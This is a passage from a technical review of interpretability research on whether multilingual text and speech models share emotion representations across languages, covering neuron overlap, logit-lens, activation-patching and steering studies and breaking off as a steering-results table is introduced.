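Fine-tuning probably inflates the correlations. Training on English labels reshapes the second-to-last layer so that it separates six English categories. A Dutch tweet then activates whichever of these patterns it resembles, and the averages in every language are mixtures of the same few patterns. These averages could correlate strongly even if the original XLM-R represented emotion quite differently in Dutch and Arabic. Fine-tuning a separate copy of the model on each language would be a more independent test. The comparison also leaves out English, so the results cannot show whether each language shares more neurons with English than with the others, as the English-centred account predicts.

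The classifier also made many mistakes. Its macro-F1, a score that combines precision and recall and gives every label equal weight, was 0.346 for Arabic, 0.420 for Japanese, 0.433 for Dutch and 0.439 for Slovenian. Random guessing among six equally common labels would score about 0.17. If the averages use the correct labels rather than the model's predictions, they include many tweets that the model misclassified. For example, if the model classifies angry Arabic tweets as sad, its sadness neurons will be active for Arabic anger and will look like anger neurons that exist only in Arabic. Consistent with this, Arabic has the lowest score and the most monolingual neurons. But misclassification cannot explain all the differences between languages, because the scores for Japanese and Slovenian differ by only 0.02 while their counts of monolingual neurons differ by a factor of more than seven.

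With a fixed threshold of 0.5, noise also makes some neurons look monolingual. If a neuron's true average for sadness is exactly 0.5 in all four languages, sampling error is equally likely to put each measured average above or below the threshold. The chance that all four are above it is 1/16, or about 6%, and the chance that exactly one is above it is 4/16, or 25%. The neuron is therefore four times as likely to be counted as monolingual as polyglot, even though it responds identically in every language.

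Even so, a polyglot share of 15% suggests that the languages share more neurons than chance would produce. If neurons crossed the threshold independently in each language and 35% crossed it in exactly one, no more than about 3% could cross it in all four. It remains unknown whether the classifier uses these neurons. Singh and colleagues did not switch any of them off, and they name such experiments as a next step.

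### Finding emotion neurons in speech models

Zhao and colleagues, whose speech study is the source of the decomposition into b and g, did switch neurons off. They cite Singh and colleagues as evidence that emotion neurons from one language fail to generalise to others. This overstates the results of Singh and colleagues, who found both shared and language-specific neurons and never tested neurons from one language on another.

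The speech study covers Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, four models that take recordings as input and produce text. Each model classified clips as anger, fear, happiness, neutral or sadness. The researchers searched for emotion neurons using clips in Amharic, Moroccan Arabic, Bengali, English, Italian, Mandarin, Polish and Urdu. They held back French, German, Persian and Russian to test whether the neurons also mattered in languages not used in the search.

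Every neuron in a model's feed-forward layers has a gate that controls how strongly it contributes to the output. For each language and emotion, the researchers measured the share of tokens on which each neuron's gate was positive, using only clips that the model had classified correctly. A neuron's score for the emotion with the highest share is that share minus the second highest, and its score for every other emotion is 0. For example, a neuron whose gate is positive on 40% of tokens in angry Urdu speech, 28% in sad speech and fewer in the rest scores 0.12 for anger and 0 for the other four emotions. The emotion neurons for Urdu anger are the 0.5% of neurons with the highest anger scores in Urdu.

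This method ignores neurons that respond to a language regardless of emotion. A neuron that fires equally often in all Polish speech scores 0 because its activity doesn't differ between emotions. In the decomposition, it contributes to u, while an emotion neuron that works only in Polish contributes to g. Language neurons can still be very important. In *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) switched off about 0.13% of the neurons in two text models and almost eliminated their ability to summarise French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian articles.

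The selected neurons differed greatly between languages. The Jaccard similarity between two languages' sets of selected neurons was mostly below 0.10, though a few pairs reached 0.15 or 0.16. The rankings of all neurons agreed somewhat better in some models. Rank correlations were mostly between 0.10 and 0.25 in Audio Flamingo 3 and Kimi-Audio but reached about 0.6 in MiniCPM.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

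Suppose that each of two languages selects a fraction r of the neurons at random. On average, a fraction r² is in both selections and 2r − r² is in at least one. The expected Jaccard similarity is therefore approximately

r² / (2r − r²) = r / (2 − r)

For r = 0.005, the chance level is about 0.0025, so a Jaccard similarity of 0.10 is about 40 times the chance level. When two sets of equal size have a Jaccard similarity of J, each shares a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of its members with the other, which is about 18% for J = 0.10.

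However, the factor of 40 is a best case. Zhao and colleagues do not state whether the Jaccard values refer to one emotion at a time or to all five together. Each neuron can score above 0 for only one emotion, so the five sets for a language do not overlap and together make up 2.5% of the neurons. If the values compare these combined sets, the Jaccard value expected by chance would be about 0.013, and 0.10 would be about eight times as high.

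Emotion neurons are also unevenly distributed across layers. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026), an earlier study of three of the same models, found that they cluster in the first layer and in certain other early and late layers. Two random selections from the same few layers overlap more than two from the whole network. If all the emotion neurons were in a quarter of the layers, r within those layers would be four times as large. The chance level would rise to about 0.01 for single emotions and about 0.05 for the combined sets, so a Jaccard similarity of 0.10 between combined sets would be only twice the chance level. A comparison with random sets that have the same number of neurons in each layer as the emotion sets would show how much of the overlap is due to this clustering.

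There is also no upper benchmark, such as the overlap between neurons found with two random halves of the English clips. These two sets would not match exactly, because the search used at most 50 correctly classified clips per emotion and language, and sometimes far fewer. MiniCPM answered "neutral" so often that it recognised less than 1% of fearful clips, which left only 36 for the whole search and none in Arabic or Polish. If the neurons from two halves of one language's clips had a Jaccard similarity of 0.3, for example, a similarity of 0.10 between languages would be much weaker evidence that the neurons are separate.

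### Why different neurons can form the same direction

Small differences in firing rates can change which neurons a search selects. A neuron that fires on 30% of tokens in angry English speech and 29% in sad speech counts as a weak anger neuron. If the percentages are reversed in Urdu, it scores 0 for anger there, even though it behaves almost identically in both languages. Such reversals also lower the rank correlations.

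The problem is greatest when many neurons carry information about emotion. Reichman and colleagues found that, on average across six basic emotions, 75% of the neurons in a layer of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B passed their selectivity threshold of 0.9. The figure was 98% for sadness and 48% for fear, and it changed little between the first layer and the last.

These percentages are surprisingly high. Radwan and colleagues needed a probe on the full hidden state to score just above 0.9 on film reviews, and a typical neuron in Llama seems to do almost as well alone. The texts were probably much easier, especially if they were sentences that a model had rewritten to express one emotion clearly. Reichman and colleagues also did not compare the neurons between languages. But if the true proportion is near 75%, a search that keeps the top 0.5% of neurons finds only about one in 150 of those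 that distinguish an emotion. The same search in another language could find a different one in 150 from the same pool.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose each neuron has a weight in each of two languages' anger directions, and the weights are normally distributed with a mean of 0. If the weights have a correlation of 0.9, the cosine between the directions is also about 0.9, but the two languages share only about half of their top 0.5% of neurons, a Jaccard similarity of 0.34. With a correlation of 0.6, they share about 15%, a Jaccard similarity of 0.08. The low values in the speech study are therefore compatible with directions 53 degrees apart, which is far closer than two random directions in a large space. They do not prove such alignment, because real firing rates may not follow this distribution.

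### Combining evidence from several languages

Zhao and colleagues tried three ways of finding neurons that matter in all languages. Overlap Fusion gives each neuron its lowest score in any language, after putting the scores of different languages on a common scale. Joint Fusion pools the firing counts from all the languages and scores them as if they came from one. Consistency-Regularized Fusion takes the mean score across languages and subtracts a penalty for variation:

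fused score = mean − λ × standard deviation

If one neuron has scores of 3, 3 and 3 in three languages and another has 5, 3 and 1, both have a mean of 3. Overlap Fusion gives them 3 and 1. With λ = 0.3, the value the researchers chose, Consistency-Regularized Fusion gives them 3 and about 2.5. Both methods rank the steady neuron higher, but Consistency-Regularized Fusion lowers the other neuron's score less.

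Small penalties worked best. As λ rose above 1, the selected neurons quickly lost their effect on the models, and at λ = 3 they were hardly better than randomly chosen ones. A heavy penalty favours neurons that respond weakly in every language. It also penalises neurons whose scores vary only because one language has few usable clips. The benefit therefore came from averaging scores across languages, and requiring them to agree was mostly counterproductive.

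Averaging over all languages helps because the g terms in the decomposition sum to zero, leaving only the baseline m and the shared emotion term b. Zhao and colleagues checked this by selecting neurons directly from their estimates of m + b. In the two models with usable clips for every language and emotion, these neurons were almost the same as those from Joint Fusion, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.98. In the two models with gaps in the data, the similarity was 0.41 and 0.63.

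### Switching neurons off and amplifying them

To test what the neurons do, the researchers either set the neurons' gates to zero or multiplied them by 1.5 while the model listened to new clips. They used a selectivity score to measure whether the effect was specific to one emotion. If switching off the anger neurons lowers accuracy on angry clips by 12 points, and switching off the neurons for other emotions lowers it by an average of 2, the score is −10. Amplifying the neurons for the emotion being tested should give a positive score.

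The earlier study by Zhao, Schuller and Sisman shows that such effects mainly hit the targeted emotion and are not just general damage. Switching off the top 0.5% of neurons for an emotion lowered accuracy on that emotion by 12 to 15 points, while accuracy on the other emotions rose slightly. Switching off the same number of random neurons changed accuracy by at most about half a point.

The table gives selectivity scores averaged over all 12 languages. "Fused" means Consistency-Regularized Fusion, and the language in brackets is the single language with the best neurons.

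| Model | Off, one language | Off, fused | Amplified, one language | Amplified, fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −5.83 (English) | −9.92 | 3.39 (English) | 4.45 |
| Kimi-Audio | −13.66 (Urdu) | −17.60 | 5.44 (Urdu) | 6.95 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | −7.64 (Mandarin) | −8.03 | 5.26 (Mandarin) | 6.14 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −6.99 (English) | −7.07 | 3.78 (Mandarin) | 3.47 |

Fused neurons had the stronger effect in every comparison except one. In Qwen, amplifying the Mandarin neurons worked slightly better than amplifying the fused ones, even when tested on only the four held-out languages (3.97 against 3.64). Zhao and colleagues point out that Qwen also has the lowest invariant share, so there is less common structure for fusion to capture. They do not claim that the share predicts the benefit of fusion in general. MiniCPM has the highest share, but when its neurons were switched off,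 fusion improved on the Mandarin neurons by only 0.39 points.

The neurons of a single language are more informative about the three hypotheses. In Kimi-Audio, switching off the English neurons produced an average score of −13.00 in the eight search languages and −12.80 in the four held-out ones. In 22 of the 28 comparisons that the study's per-language results allow (seven languages in four models), the English neurons had a larger effect on another language than that language's own neurons did. On Bengali clips in Kimi-Audio, for example, switching off the English neurons produced a score of −16.87, compared with −13.40 for the Bengali neurons.

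These results are hard to reconcile with largely separate codes for each language. Neurons that mattered only in the language where they were found should have had little effect in other languages, however small the overlap between the sets. The results fit a large shared pool of neurons, with the search in each language finding a different sample of it.

The results also partly support the English-centred account, but English was not always the best source. Urdu neurons had the largest average effect in Kimi-Audio, and Mandarin neurons had the largest in MiniCPM. The quality of the recordings may matter more than the language. Kimi-Audio recognised 91% of angry Urdu clips but only 11% of angry Polish ones, so the search for neurons used clearer examples in Urdu. The Polish neurons had correspondingly weak effects, and the Arabic neurons had even less effect in three of the four models.

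Low accuracy also makes the effects of switching neurons off harder to measure. Average accuracy across the five emotions was 56% in Kimi-Audio, 46% in Audio Flamingo 3, 30% in MiniCPM and 29% in Qwen, compared with 20% for guessing. A model that recognises 1% of fearful clips cannot lose more than one percentage point on fear. Small effects for fear or for Polish in MiniCPM are therefore weak evidence that the neurons do not matter.

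### What the invariant share measures

The invariant share, the fraction of emotion-related variation that is the same across languages, does not depend on how many neurons two selections have in common. It was 0.43 in Audio Flamingo 3, 0.52 in Kimi-Audio, 0.59 in MiniCPM and 0.30 in Qwen. Depending on the model, between 41% and 70% of the variation was therefore specific to a language or to its recordings. Correcting for the estimated chance variation in firing rates changed the shares by at most 0.03, so sampling noise accounts for little of this.

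As with the valence axes, the share would be above zero even if the codes were completely unrelated. With eight languages, b would then seem to have one eighth as much variance as g, which gives a share of 1/9, or about 0.11. Correcting for sampling noise does not remove this effect. This baseline is probably higher in practice, because Zhao and colleagues calculated the share only for neurons with strongly selective responses in the pooled data. This selection favours neurons with a large b, including some in which b is large by chance. Sharing in Qwen may therefore be weaker than 0.30 suggests, and the figures apply only to the selected neurons.

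Switching off or amplifying neurons had the largest effects for anger, happiness and sadness, but these emotions had lower average invariant shares (0.43, 0.41 and 0.43) than fear (0.50) and neutral (0.52). Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by how well the models recognised each emotion. The models recognised fear poorly to begin with, so their accuracy on it could not fall much, and most of them chose "neutral" by default, whether or not the neutral neurons were active. The size of an intervention's effect is therefore a poor measure of how universal an emotion's representation is.

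### One set of recordings per language

Because each language had only one collection of recordings, the measured differences between languages include differences in speakers, microphones and acting styles. For example, the English clips come from podcasts, while the Italian clips come from a crowdsourcing project in which people acted out emotions.

The recordings seem to matter a great deal. When the researchers compared the language-specific parts of the activations, similarity depended at least as much on whether the speech was acted or natural as on how closely related the languages were. In their earlier study, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman found that emotion neurons from one English dataset transferred only partially to another English dataset. The Jaccard similarity between two English datasets would be a useful comparison. If it were also around 0.10, the low overlap between languages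 would be little evidence that emotion neurons differ by language.

The same limitation affects a test in which the researchers left out one search language at a time. Each omission weakened the fused neurons somewhat, even when the missing language was a low-resource one. This suggests that no single language was responsible for the result, but Bengali, for example, might have helped by adding another recording style rather than another language.

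The shares of language-invariant neurons found in speech models may not hold for text models, which need to be measured separately. Listeners can often hear anger in a voice without understanding the words, so a model could share neurons for loudness or pitch between languages even if it represented written emotion separately. Differences in how actors perform an emotion also have no direct equivalent in text.

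### Overlap among other kinds of neurons

Studies of text models that use translated material avoid some of these problems. In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) searched three models for neurons that contribute to social stereotypes, using versions of the same stereotypes in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. For each language, they selected the 500 neurons that most increased the model's preference for a stereotypical answer over a less stereotypical one.

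Pairs of languages shared between 6.6% and 30.6% of these neurons, equivalent to a Jaccard similarity of 0.03 to 0.18, which is close to the range for emotion in speech. The highest overlap was between English and Chinese in Llama 3.1 8B. Low Jaccard similarity is therefore not unique to emotion or to mismatched recordings, although the two studies selected neurons differently and their similar ranges could be a coincidence. The neurons in the bias study also clustered in a few layers, mainly the last two, which raises the overlap expected by chance.

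Gamboa and colleagues found little overlap between the bias neurons for Filipino and those for other languages, and inferred that models encode bias differently in low-resource languages. But their Filipino data contained only stereotypes about gender and sexuality, whereas the data for the other languages also covered age, religion, nationality, disability and social class. The overlap between neurons for different types of bias was as low as 11.4% in Llama, so the missing topics could explain some of the low overlap between languages.

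Their study also shows how much the search method matters. Switching off the neurons that most affected the models' answers reduced bias by 22% to 85%, while switching off neurons chosen only for how selectively they fired reduced it by 1% to 20%. The speech study found its emotion neurons with a different firing-rate method, which was validated by switching those neurons off. Still, a search for the neurons with the greatest effect on the answer could select different ones and give a different overlap between languages.

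Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, examined how the sharing of neurons between languages develops during training. In BLOOM, a family of multilingual models, they looked for neurons that respond to concepts such as "house" or "earthquake" in machine-translated sentences. For each pair of languages, they compared the top 500 neurons and also correlated the scores of all neurons, which avoids an arbitrary cut-off. Both measures rose during training. Languages with the same script were often more alike, but four Dravidian languages of India were similar despite their different scripts, so shared word fragments cannot be the only cause.

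Towards the end of training, researchers could use neurons they had identified from Spanish text to make the model write coherently about a chosen subject, but it wrote in English. The neurons seem to represent the concept but not the language, which does not explain why the output was in English.

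## Whether emotion is processed through English

Even without steering, when a multilingual model writes French or Chinese, its middle layers often predict the English word before the last layers produce the French or Chinese one. If models process emotion the same way, they might convert a sad Hausa sentence into something close to English "sad" before doing anything else with it, and could lose distinctions that English doesn't make.

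### How the logit lens works

The evidence for this detour comes mainly from the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A language model ends by turning its final hidden state into a prediction of the next token. It multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and so gets one score per token. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The logit lens applies this last step to a hidden state h from an earlier layer:

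p(token | h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output layer. The most probable token is roughly what the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers.

Schut and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the French opening "Le bateau naviguait en douceur sur l'" (the boat sailed smoothly on the). The model continued in French about the water, the lake and the sun. In the middle layers, the lens showed these three nouns in English, but it did not show grammatical words such as "du" and "le" in English. In a Dutch example, "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote "kweken" (to grow), which suggests that the model may plan some words in English.

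Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 simple tasks, such as repeating or translating a single word, and found that the middle hidden states were closer to English tokens than to tokens of the output language. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) extended the test to ordinary text. They ran 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia through the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and compared the probabilities the lens assigned to the next Chinese token and to its English translation. In the early layers, neither probability was better than chance. From layer 17 to layer 31, the English token was more probable, and the Chinese token overtook it only at the end.

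This comparison can easily miss emotion words because it requires the next token to be a complete Chinese word with a dictionary translation that is also a single token. Wu and colleagues illustrate this filter with the Chinese for "Today is a happy day". Llama 3 splits the word for "happy" into two tokens, so the filter excludes it and keeps only "today".

### English words in four models

To measure how often models route words through English, Schut and colleagues had each of four models generate 720 sentences and examined the results in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. For each word, GPT-4o picked the closest match among the English words the lens had found and rated it from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 (a close synonym) or 5 (an exact translation) counted as routing through English. The researchers checked 100 of the ratings by hand.

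The table shows the results for Mandarin. The third column gives the number of words in a separate list, which the researchers used for steering, that each model stores as a single token.

| Model | Main training languages | Mandarin words stored as one token | Mandarin words routed through English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 | 50 of 64 | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 0 of 64 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 35 of 64 | 55% |
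| Aya 23 35B | 23 | 47 of 64 | 41% |

The more languages a model's developers had focused on, the less the model routed through English. But four models are too few to establish a trend, and Aya is the only one with Mandarin among its main training languages. Schut and colleagues also suggest that smaller models route more through English because they have less room for separate representations. Aya does not fit this explanation, since it is half the size of Llama 3.1 70B but routed through English the least.

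Tokenisation could explain part of the result for Mixtral. The lens shows one token at a time, and Mixtral splits each of the 64 Mandarin words into more than one token, so the lens could not have shown any of them whole, even if Mixtral had represented them in a purely Chinese way. Tokenisation is unlikely to explain the 30-percentage-point difference between Gemma's and Aya's shares, because the two models store similar numbers of Mandarin words as single tokens.

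The percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. A search through many layers that also accepts close synonyms will find some matches by chance, and searching for the English equivalent of an unrelated word would show how many. Another useful baseline would be how often French words appear in those layers while a model is writing Dutch. If they appeared nearly as often as English words, English would not be a special intermediate stage. Words spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in English and Dutch, are also ambiguous, and Schut and colleagues marked them separately in their results.

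Routing through English was most common for nouns and verbs, and rare in Aya and Llama for prepositions and determiners. The researchers attribute this to nouns and verbs carrying more of the meaning. Emotion words also carry a lot of meaning, but there are no separate figures for them.

### How a language-neutral state can look English

The main objection to the English-pivot reading is that the lens can only output words. The vocabulary has no entry for sadness in general, so the lens will translate even a hidden state that represents sadness independently of language into "sad", "triste" or some other word. If the output layer favours English, that word will usually be English.

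Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, one for sadness and one for language, with positive values for English and negative ones for Spanish. The row of the output matrix for "sad" is (2, 1), and the row for "triste" is (1.5, −2). "Sad" has the larger first coordinate, perhaps because the model saw it much more often in training. A middle layer holds the state (3, 0), which is sad but neutral between the languages. The scores are

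"sad": 3 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 6
"triste": 3 × 1.5 + 0 × (−2) = 4.5

If these were the only two tokens, softmax would give "sad" a probability of 82%. A later layer then adds the information that the output should be in Spanish, which moves the state to (3, −1). The scores become 5 for "sad" and 6.5 for "triste", so "triste" now has a probability of 82%. The model started with a language-neutral concept and added a language, but through the lens it seems to have started with an English word and translated it.

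Languages can share a space even when a model's middle layers do not appear to favor English, as in BLOOM. Wu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states of 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences, then subtracted the average similarity of mismatched sentences in the same layer. The same correction would have made the centroid cosines in the study by Reichman and colleagues much easier to interpret. Translations were closer than mismatched sentences, especially in the middle layers, and this was also true of BLOOM. BLOOM was trained on a fairly balanced mixture of languages, and the lens showed no dominant language in its middle layers, where the closest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning.

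When a dominant language appears in a model's middle layers, it is not always English. In Baichuan 2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, the middle layers were closer to Chinese even when the input was English. English words also appear when the input is not in a human language. When Llama 2 processes a Python list, its middle layers tend to predict "and" after a comma. Wu and colleagues conclude that models have a shared space, or "semantic hub", which researchers can partly interpret through the dominant language. This conclusion falls between the language-neutral and English-centred accounts. The dominant language could have shaped the shared space, the output matrix or both, and the lens cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

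The lens is also poorly suited to studying emotion. It shows the predicted next word, but much of the emotion in a text isn't in that word. In an angry complaint, the next word may well be "the", and the lens would then show "the" but not the anger. It also shows only the best match in the vocabulary and discards the rest of the hidden state. Portuguese *saudade*, a longing for someone or something absent, might show up as "longing". The model could still represent the difference between the two, because the hidden state contains thousands of numbers besides those that make "longing" the top word.

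### Copying hidden states between prompts

Activation patching avoids the problem with the output matrix. Researchers run a model on one prompt, save a hidden state, and insert it at the same layer while the model processes another prompt. The remaining layers then run as usual, so any change in the answer must come from the inserted state.

Suppose one prompt asks for the Italian translation of German *Trauer* (grief), and another asks for the Chinese translation of French *joie* (joy). Researchers replace the hidden state for *joie* at one layer with the hidden state for *Trauer* at the same layer. If the model answers with the Chinese word for grief, the inserted state has changed the concept but not the output language, so the two are separable at that layer.

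If a model produces the correct Chinese word after researchers insert its German state for grief, that does not yet show that the concept is language-neutral. The inserted state could be specifically German, and the later layers could translate it because the model knows both languages. In a stricter test, researchers insert the average of the states for grief in several languages. If each language has a separate code, the later layers should translate this average poorly. If the languages share a code, averaging removes most of the language-specific part g and leaves the shared part b, so the translation should be at least as good as before.

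Dumas and colleagues (2024) followed up the work of Wendler and colleagues with patching experiments on translation prompts. According to Schut and colleagues' summary, these experiments showed that the model picks up the target language early in processing, and they provided further evidence for language-agnostic concepts. The Wendler and Dumas groups both argue that the concept space is universal but lies closer to English output than to output in other languages. On this view, English words appear in the middle layers because of that closeness, and the model does not need to translate into English first.

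Schut and colleagues used a form of patching called causal tracing. They added noise to the tokens for "Canada" in a question about its capital, so that the model no longer answered "Ottawa". They then restored the original hidden state at one layer and one position at a time, and measured how much the probability of "Ottawa" recovered. The most important layers were similar in every language. However, this only shows where the fact is stored, and two languages could store it in the same layers but represent it quite differently.

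They also blended the hidden states for the same question in two languages, for example Dutch and English:

α × h(Dutch question) + (1 − α) × h(English question)

As α rises from 0 to 1, the blend changes from English to Dutch. For most models, accuracy stayed between the levels for the two languages, and the models were most likely to answer in English. The researchers take this as evidence that the languages share a representation of the fact and that the models are biased toward English. The test is lenient, though, because both halves of the blend contain information that leads to "Ottawa". Even if the model represented the fact separately in each language, it might have found enough of either representation to answer correctly. Blending the Dutch question about Canada with the English question about France would be more informative, because the model would have to keep the language and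 the fact apart.

### The case for a causal role

Those who believe that English plays a causal role rely mostly on evidence from steering. If a model works in an English-based representation and maps Dutch onto it imperfectly, a Dutch vector is a distorted copy of the English one and should steer even Dutch text less well than the English vector does.

Schut and colleagues tested this with 72 target words in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. Each word had ten example sentences and ten prompts per language, which native speakers corrected. They calculated a topic vector from the difference between sentences about the target word and contrasting sentences. They then added this vector and a second one, which encouraged the desired output language, to the hidden states. A trial succeeded if the generated sentence contained the target word and was not stuttering or incoherent.

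English topic vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. They were also the least sensitive to the choice of layer. The researchers conclude that the space is not universal, because if it were, vectors from all languages should have worked about equally well.

Very little of this concerns emotion. The targets were mostly everyday words such as "animal", "bus" and "chair", with some unusual ones such as "thermodynamics". "Happy" was the only clear emotion word, although "good", "bad" and "beautiful" are evaluative. The researchers do not report success by word. They illustrate their method with "love" minus "hate", but neither word was a target. Even for "happy", success meant only that the word appeared, so a German sentence about someone who was not *glücklich* would have counted. An emotion vector, by contrast, should make a text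 sound happy whether or not the word appears.

English vectors could also be better simply because they are less noisy. Suppose all languages share one direction for "animal", and every vector is an estimate of it from a few sentences. The English estimate has a cosine of 0.95 with the true direction and the Dutch estimate has one of 0.85. If their errors are unrelated, the cosine between the two estimates is

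0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 0.81

The English vector would then steer Dutch text better than the Dutch vector, even if the model had no English-centred code. Schut and colleagues found cosines of about 0.8 between topic vectors from different languages, which is compatible with this explanation. They also found that adding a language vector made the topic vectors more similar, which suggests that at least some of the difference was systematic. Comparing two English vectors for the same word, each computed from half of the sentences, would show how much of the difference was noise.

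In response to the patching evidence, Schut and colleagues suggest that a model may encode a concept in several ways and use only some of them when it writes. The logit lens would then show which concepts are present, while steering would show which ones affect the output. This is a good argument against relying on the lens but a weaker one against patching, because if inserting a hidden state changes the answer, the model must be using something in that state.

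Their other suggestion, that the tasks differ, is more convincing. Wendler, Dumas and their colleagues asked for a single correct token, whereas open-ended writing can continue in many ways. A model could use a language-neutral concept to translate "grief" and still rely on English when choosing what to write about. Emotional writing is closer to open-ended writing than to translating a word, so the steering results may be the better guide to it, even though they cover almost no emotion.

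### Steering sentiment in Spanish and Chinese

Wu and colleagues ran a steering experiment on sentiment. They had Llama 3 continue 1,000 Spanish text openings from a sentiment dataset and 1,000 Chinese ones from Amazon reviews. They first told the model that all the text would be in Spanish or Chinese, because it otherwise tended to switch to English.

To make the English steering vector, the researchers subtracted the hidden state for "Bad" from that for "Good" at layer 17. They multiplied the difference by 5 and added it at the same layer, at the beginning of the text. To make the continuation more negative, they reversed the vector. The Spanish vector came from "Bueno" and "Malo", and the Chinese one from their Chinese equivalents. The researchers used hidden states rather than rows of the output matrix, because the rows for "Good" and "Bueno" could be similar just from the model aligning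 its vocabulary, even if the middle layers shared nothing.

A sentiment classifier scored the continuations, with higher scores for more positive text. Disfluency is perplexity, a measure of how poorly a larger Llama model predicts the continuation, so lower is better. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the continuation and the opening, computed with a separate model. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

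| Text | Intended change | Words used | Sentiment | Disfluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | None | None | 0.143 | 7.35 | 0.861 |
| Spanish | More negative | Spanish | 0.125 | 10.54 | 0.842 |
| Spanish | More negative | English | 0.139 | 8.75 | 0.857 |
| Spanish | More positive | Spanish | 0.175 | 7.98 | 0.856 |
| Spanish | More positive | English | 0.159 | 7.35 | 0.859 |
| Chinese | None | None | 0.178 | 11.06 | 0.869 |
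| Chinese | More negative | Chinese | 0.152 | 10.78 | 0.866 |
| Chinese | More negative | English | 0.161 | 11.36 | 0.864 |
| Chinese | More positive | Chinese | 0.153 | 11.12 | 0.870 |
| Chinese | More positive | English | 0.179 | 10.90 | 0.869 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that English words steer the model about as well as words in the text's own language, as expected if the hub is shared. On average, the English words moved the sentiment score 0.010 in the intended direction, and the Spanish or Chinese words moved it 0.013. The English words also reduced fluency and relevance only slightly.

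These effects are tiny. The sentiment scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.04. If the runs were independent, only one of the eight changes is more than twice its standard error: the increase from 0.143 to 0.175 when Spanish words made Spanish text more positive. Steering with the Chinese words for "good" and "bad" lowered the score in both directions. The results are weak evidence for a shared sentiment direction, because two vectors that barely work will look equally effective whether or not they point the same way. Comparing each steered continuation with the unsteered one from the same opening could reveal effects that the averages hide.

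Llama 2 produced a much clearer result when the researchers tried to make Spanish text more negative. The vector from the Spanish word pair barely changed the score, which was 0.143 compared with 0.144 without steering. The vector from the English pair lowered it to 0.097, a drop of about five standard errors. Disfluency was nearly the same with both vectors, so the English vector did not lower the score by degrading the text.

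The English-centred account predicts an English advantage of this kind, but the advantage could also come from the particular words chosen. Spanish speakers often begin a sentence with "bueno" to mean "well", so its hidden state may be less related to approval than the hidden state of "Good". A vector averaged over many pairs of positive and negative words would depend less on any single word.

Another Llama 2 condition shows how fragile the method is. Using Chinese words to make Chinese text more positive raised average disfluency from 14.63 to 545.94, with a standard deviation of 1,544, while using English words resulted in a disfluency of 14.14. A single run with a perplexity of several thousand would be enough to produce the Chinese-word figures. The increase looks like linguistic collapse, in which steered output becomes incoherent.

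Even a precise finding that English and Spanish vectors steer Spanish text equally well would not show whether the space is language-neutral or English-centred. If Llama maps "Bueno" accurately onto an English-based code, the two vectors will be almost identical, and both will work. Comparing English with a third language would be more informative, because if English vectors steered Spanish text better than equally reliable German ones, that would suggest an English-centred space. Schut and colleagues made such comparisons for topics, but Wu and colleagues used only English and the language of the text.

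### What is missing for emotion

The claim that models process emotion through English therefore rests mainly on research about general meaning, using words such as "water" and "lake", and on a few sentiment experiments. Wu and colleagues ran one of these experiments. Laurent and colleagues compared English sentiment vectors with multilingual ones in low-resource languages, and Radwan and colleagues attributed the failure of valence axes from other languages in Qwen3-4B to an English bias. None of these studies shows that a model must go through English to represent anger or grief.

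Researchers could test whether emotion is processed through English by interfering with the English stage directly. While a model continues a sad Spanish story, they could remove from its middle layers the direction that separates "sad" from "triste" in the output matrix, so that the lens no longer favours the English word. If the continuation remained just as sad, the English word was probably a by-product of the lens. If it became more neutral while Spanish fluency and topic stayed the same, that would be much stronger evidence that English plays a causal role. Researchers would also need to remove random directions of the same size as a control.

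## Steering emotion in one language with vectors from another

Researchers use "emotion steering" for three different changes. If a model reads a Spanish sentence about a lost dog, steering could change the emotion the model attributes to the sentence, so that it answers "joy" when asked what the sentence expresses. Steering could also change the emotion the model expresses, so that it continues the story cheerfully. Or it could make the model label emotions, so that it answers "sadness" instead of continuing the story.

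A vector that only makes the model perform the labelling task doesn't need to contain any particular emotion, because the model can identify the emotion from the sentence itself. Steering in another language is therefore much better evidence of a shared emotion code if it changes the emotion the model attributes or expresses. Wu and colleagues tried to change expressed sentiment in Spanish and Chinese, with mostly tiny effects, and Schut and colleagues steered topics. Two other studies report much larger effects, one on attributed emotion and one on the labelling task.

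### Changing the emotion a model attributes to a text

Reichman and colleagues trained a separate steering module for each of nine emotions. They first selected the layers in which adding an emotion's centroid direction made that emotion easier to tell apart from the others. In each selected layer, the module calculates the hidden state's coordinates along the first 40 directions of the emotion subspace. A small neural network f turns these coordinates into a shift, which the module adds to the hidden state. In simplified form, the operation is

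h ← h + f(hV₄₀)V₄₀ᵀ

where V₄₀ contains the 40 directions. An ordinary steering vector is the same for every text, but this shift depends on the hidden state.

During training, the researchers prompted the model for an emotion and rewarded the module if the target word, such as "sad", became the most likely answer. They also trained the module to make the target's synonyms about 22,000 times as probable as the other emotion words (a difference of 10 in log probability), and penalised changes to the final hidden state to preserve the rest of the text's meaning.

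The table shows how often the models chose the target emotion before and after steering, averaged over the nine emotions. The average for other languages includes the Hindi figures.

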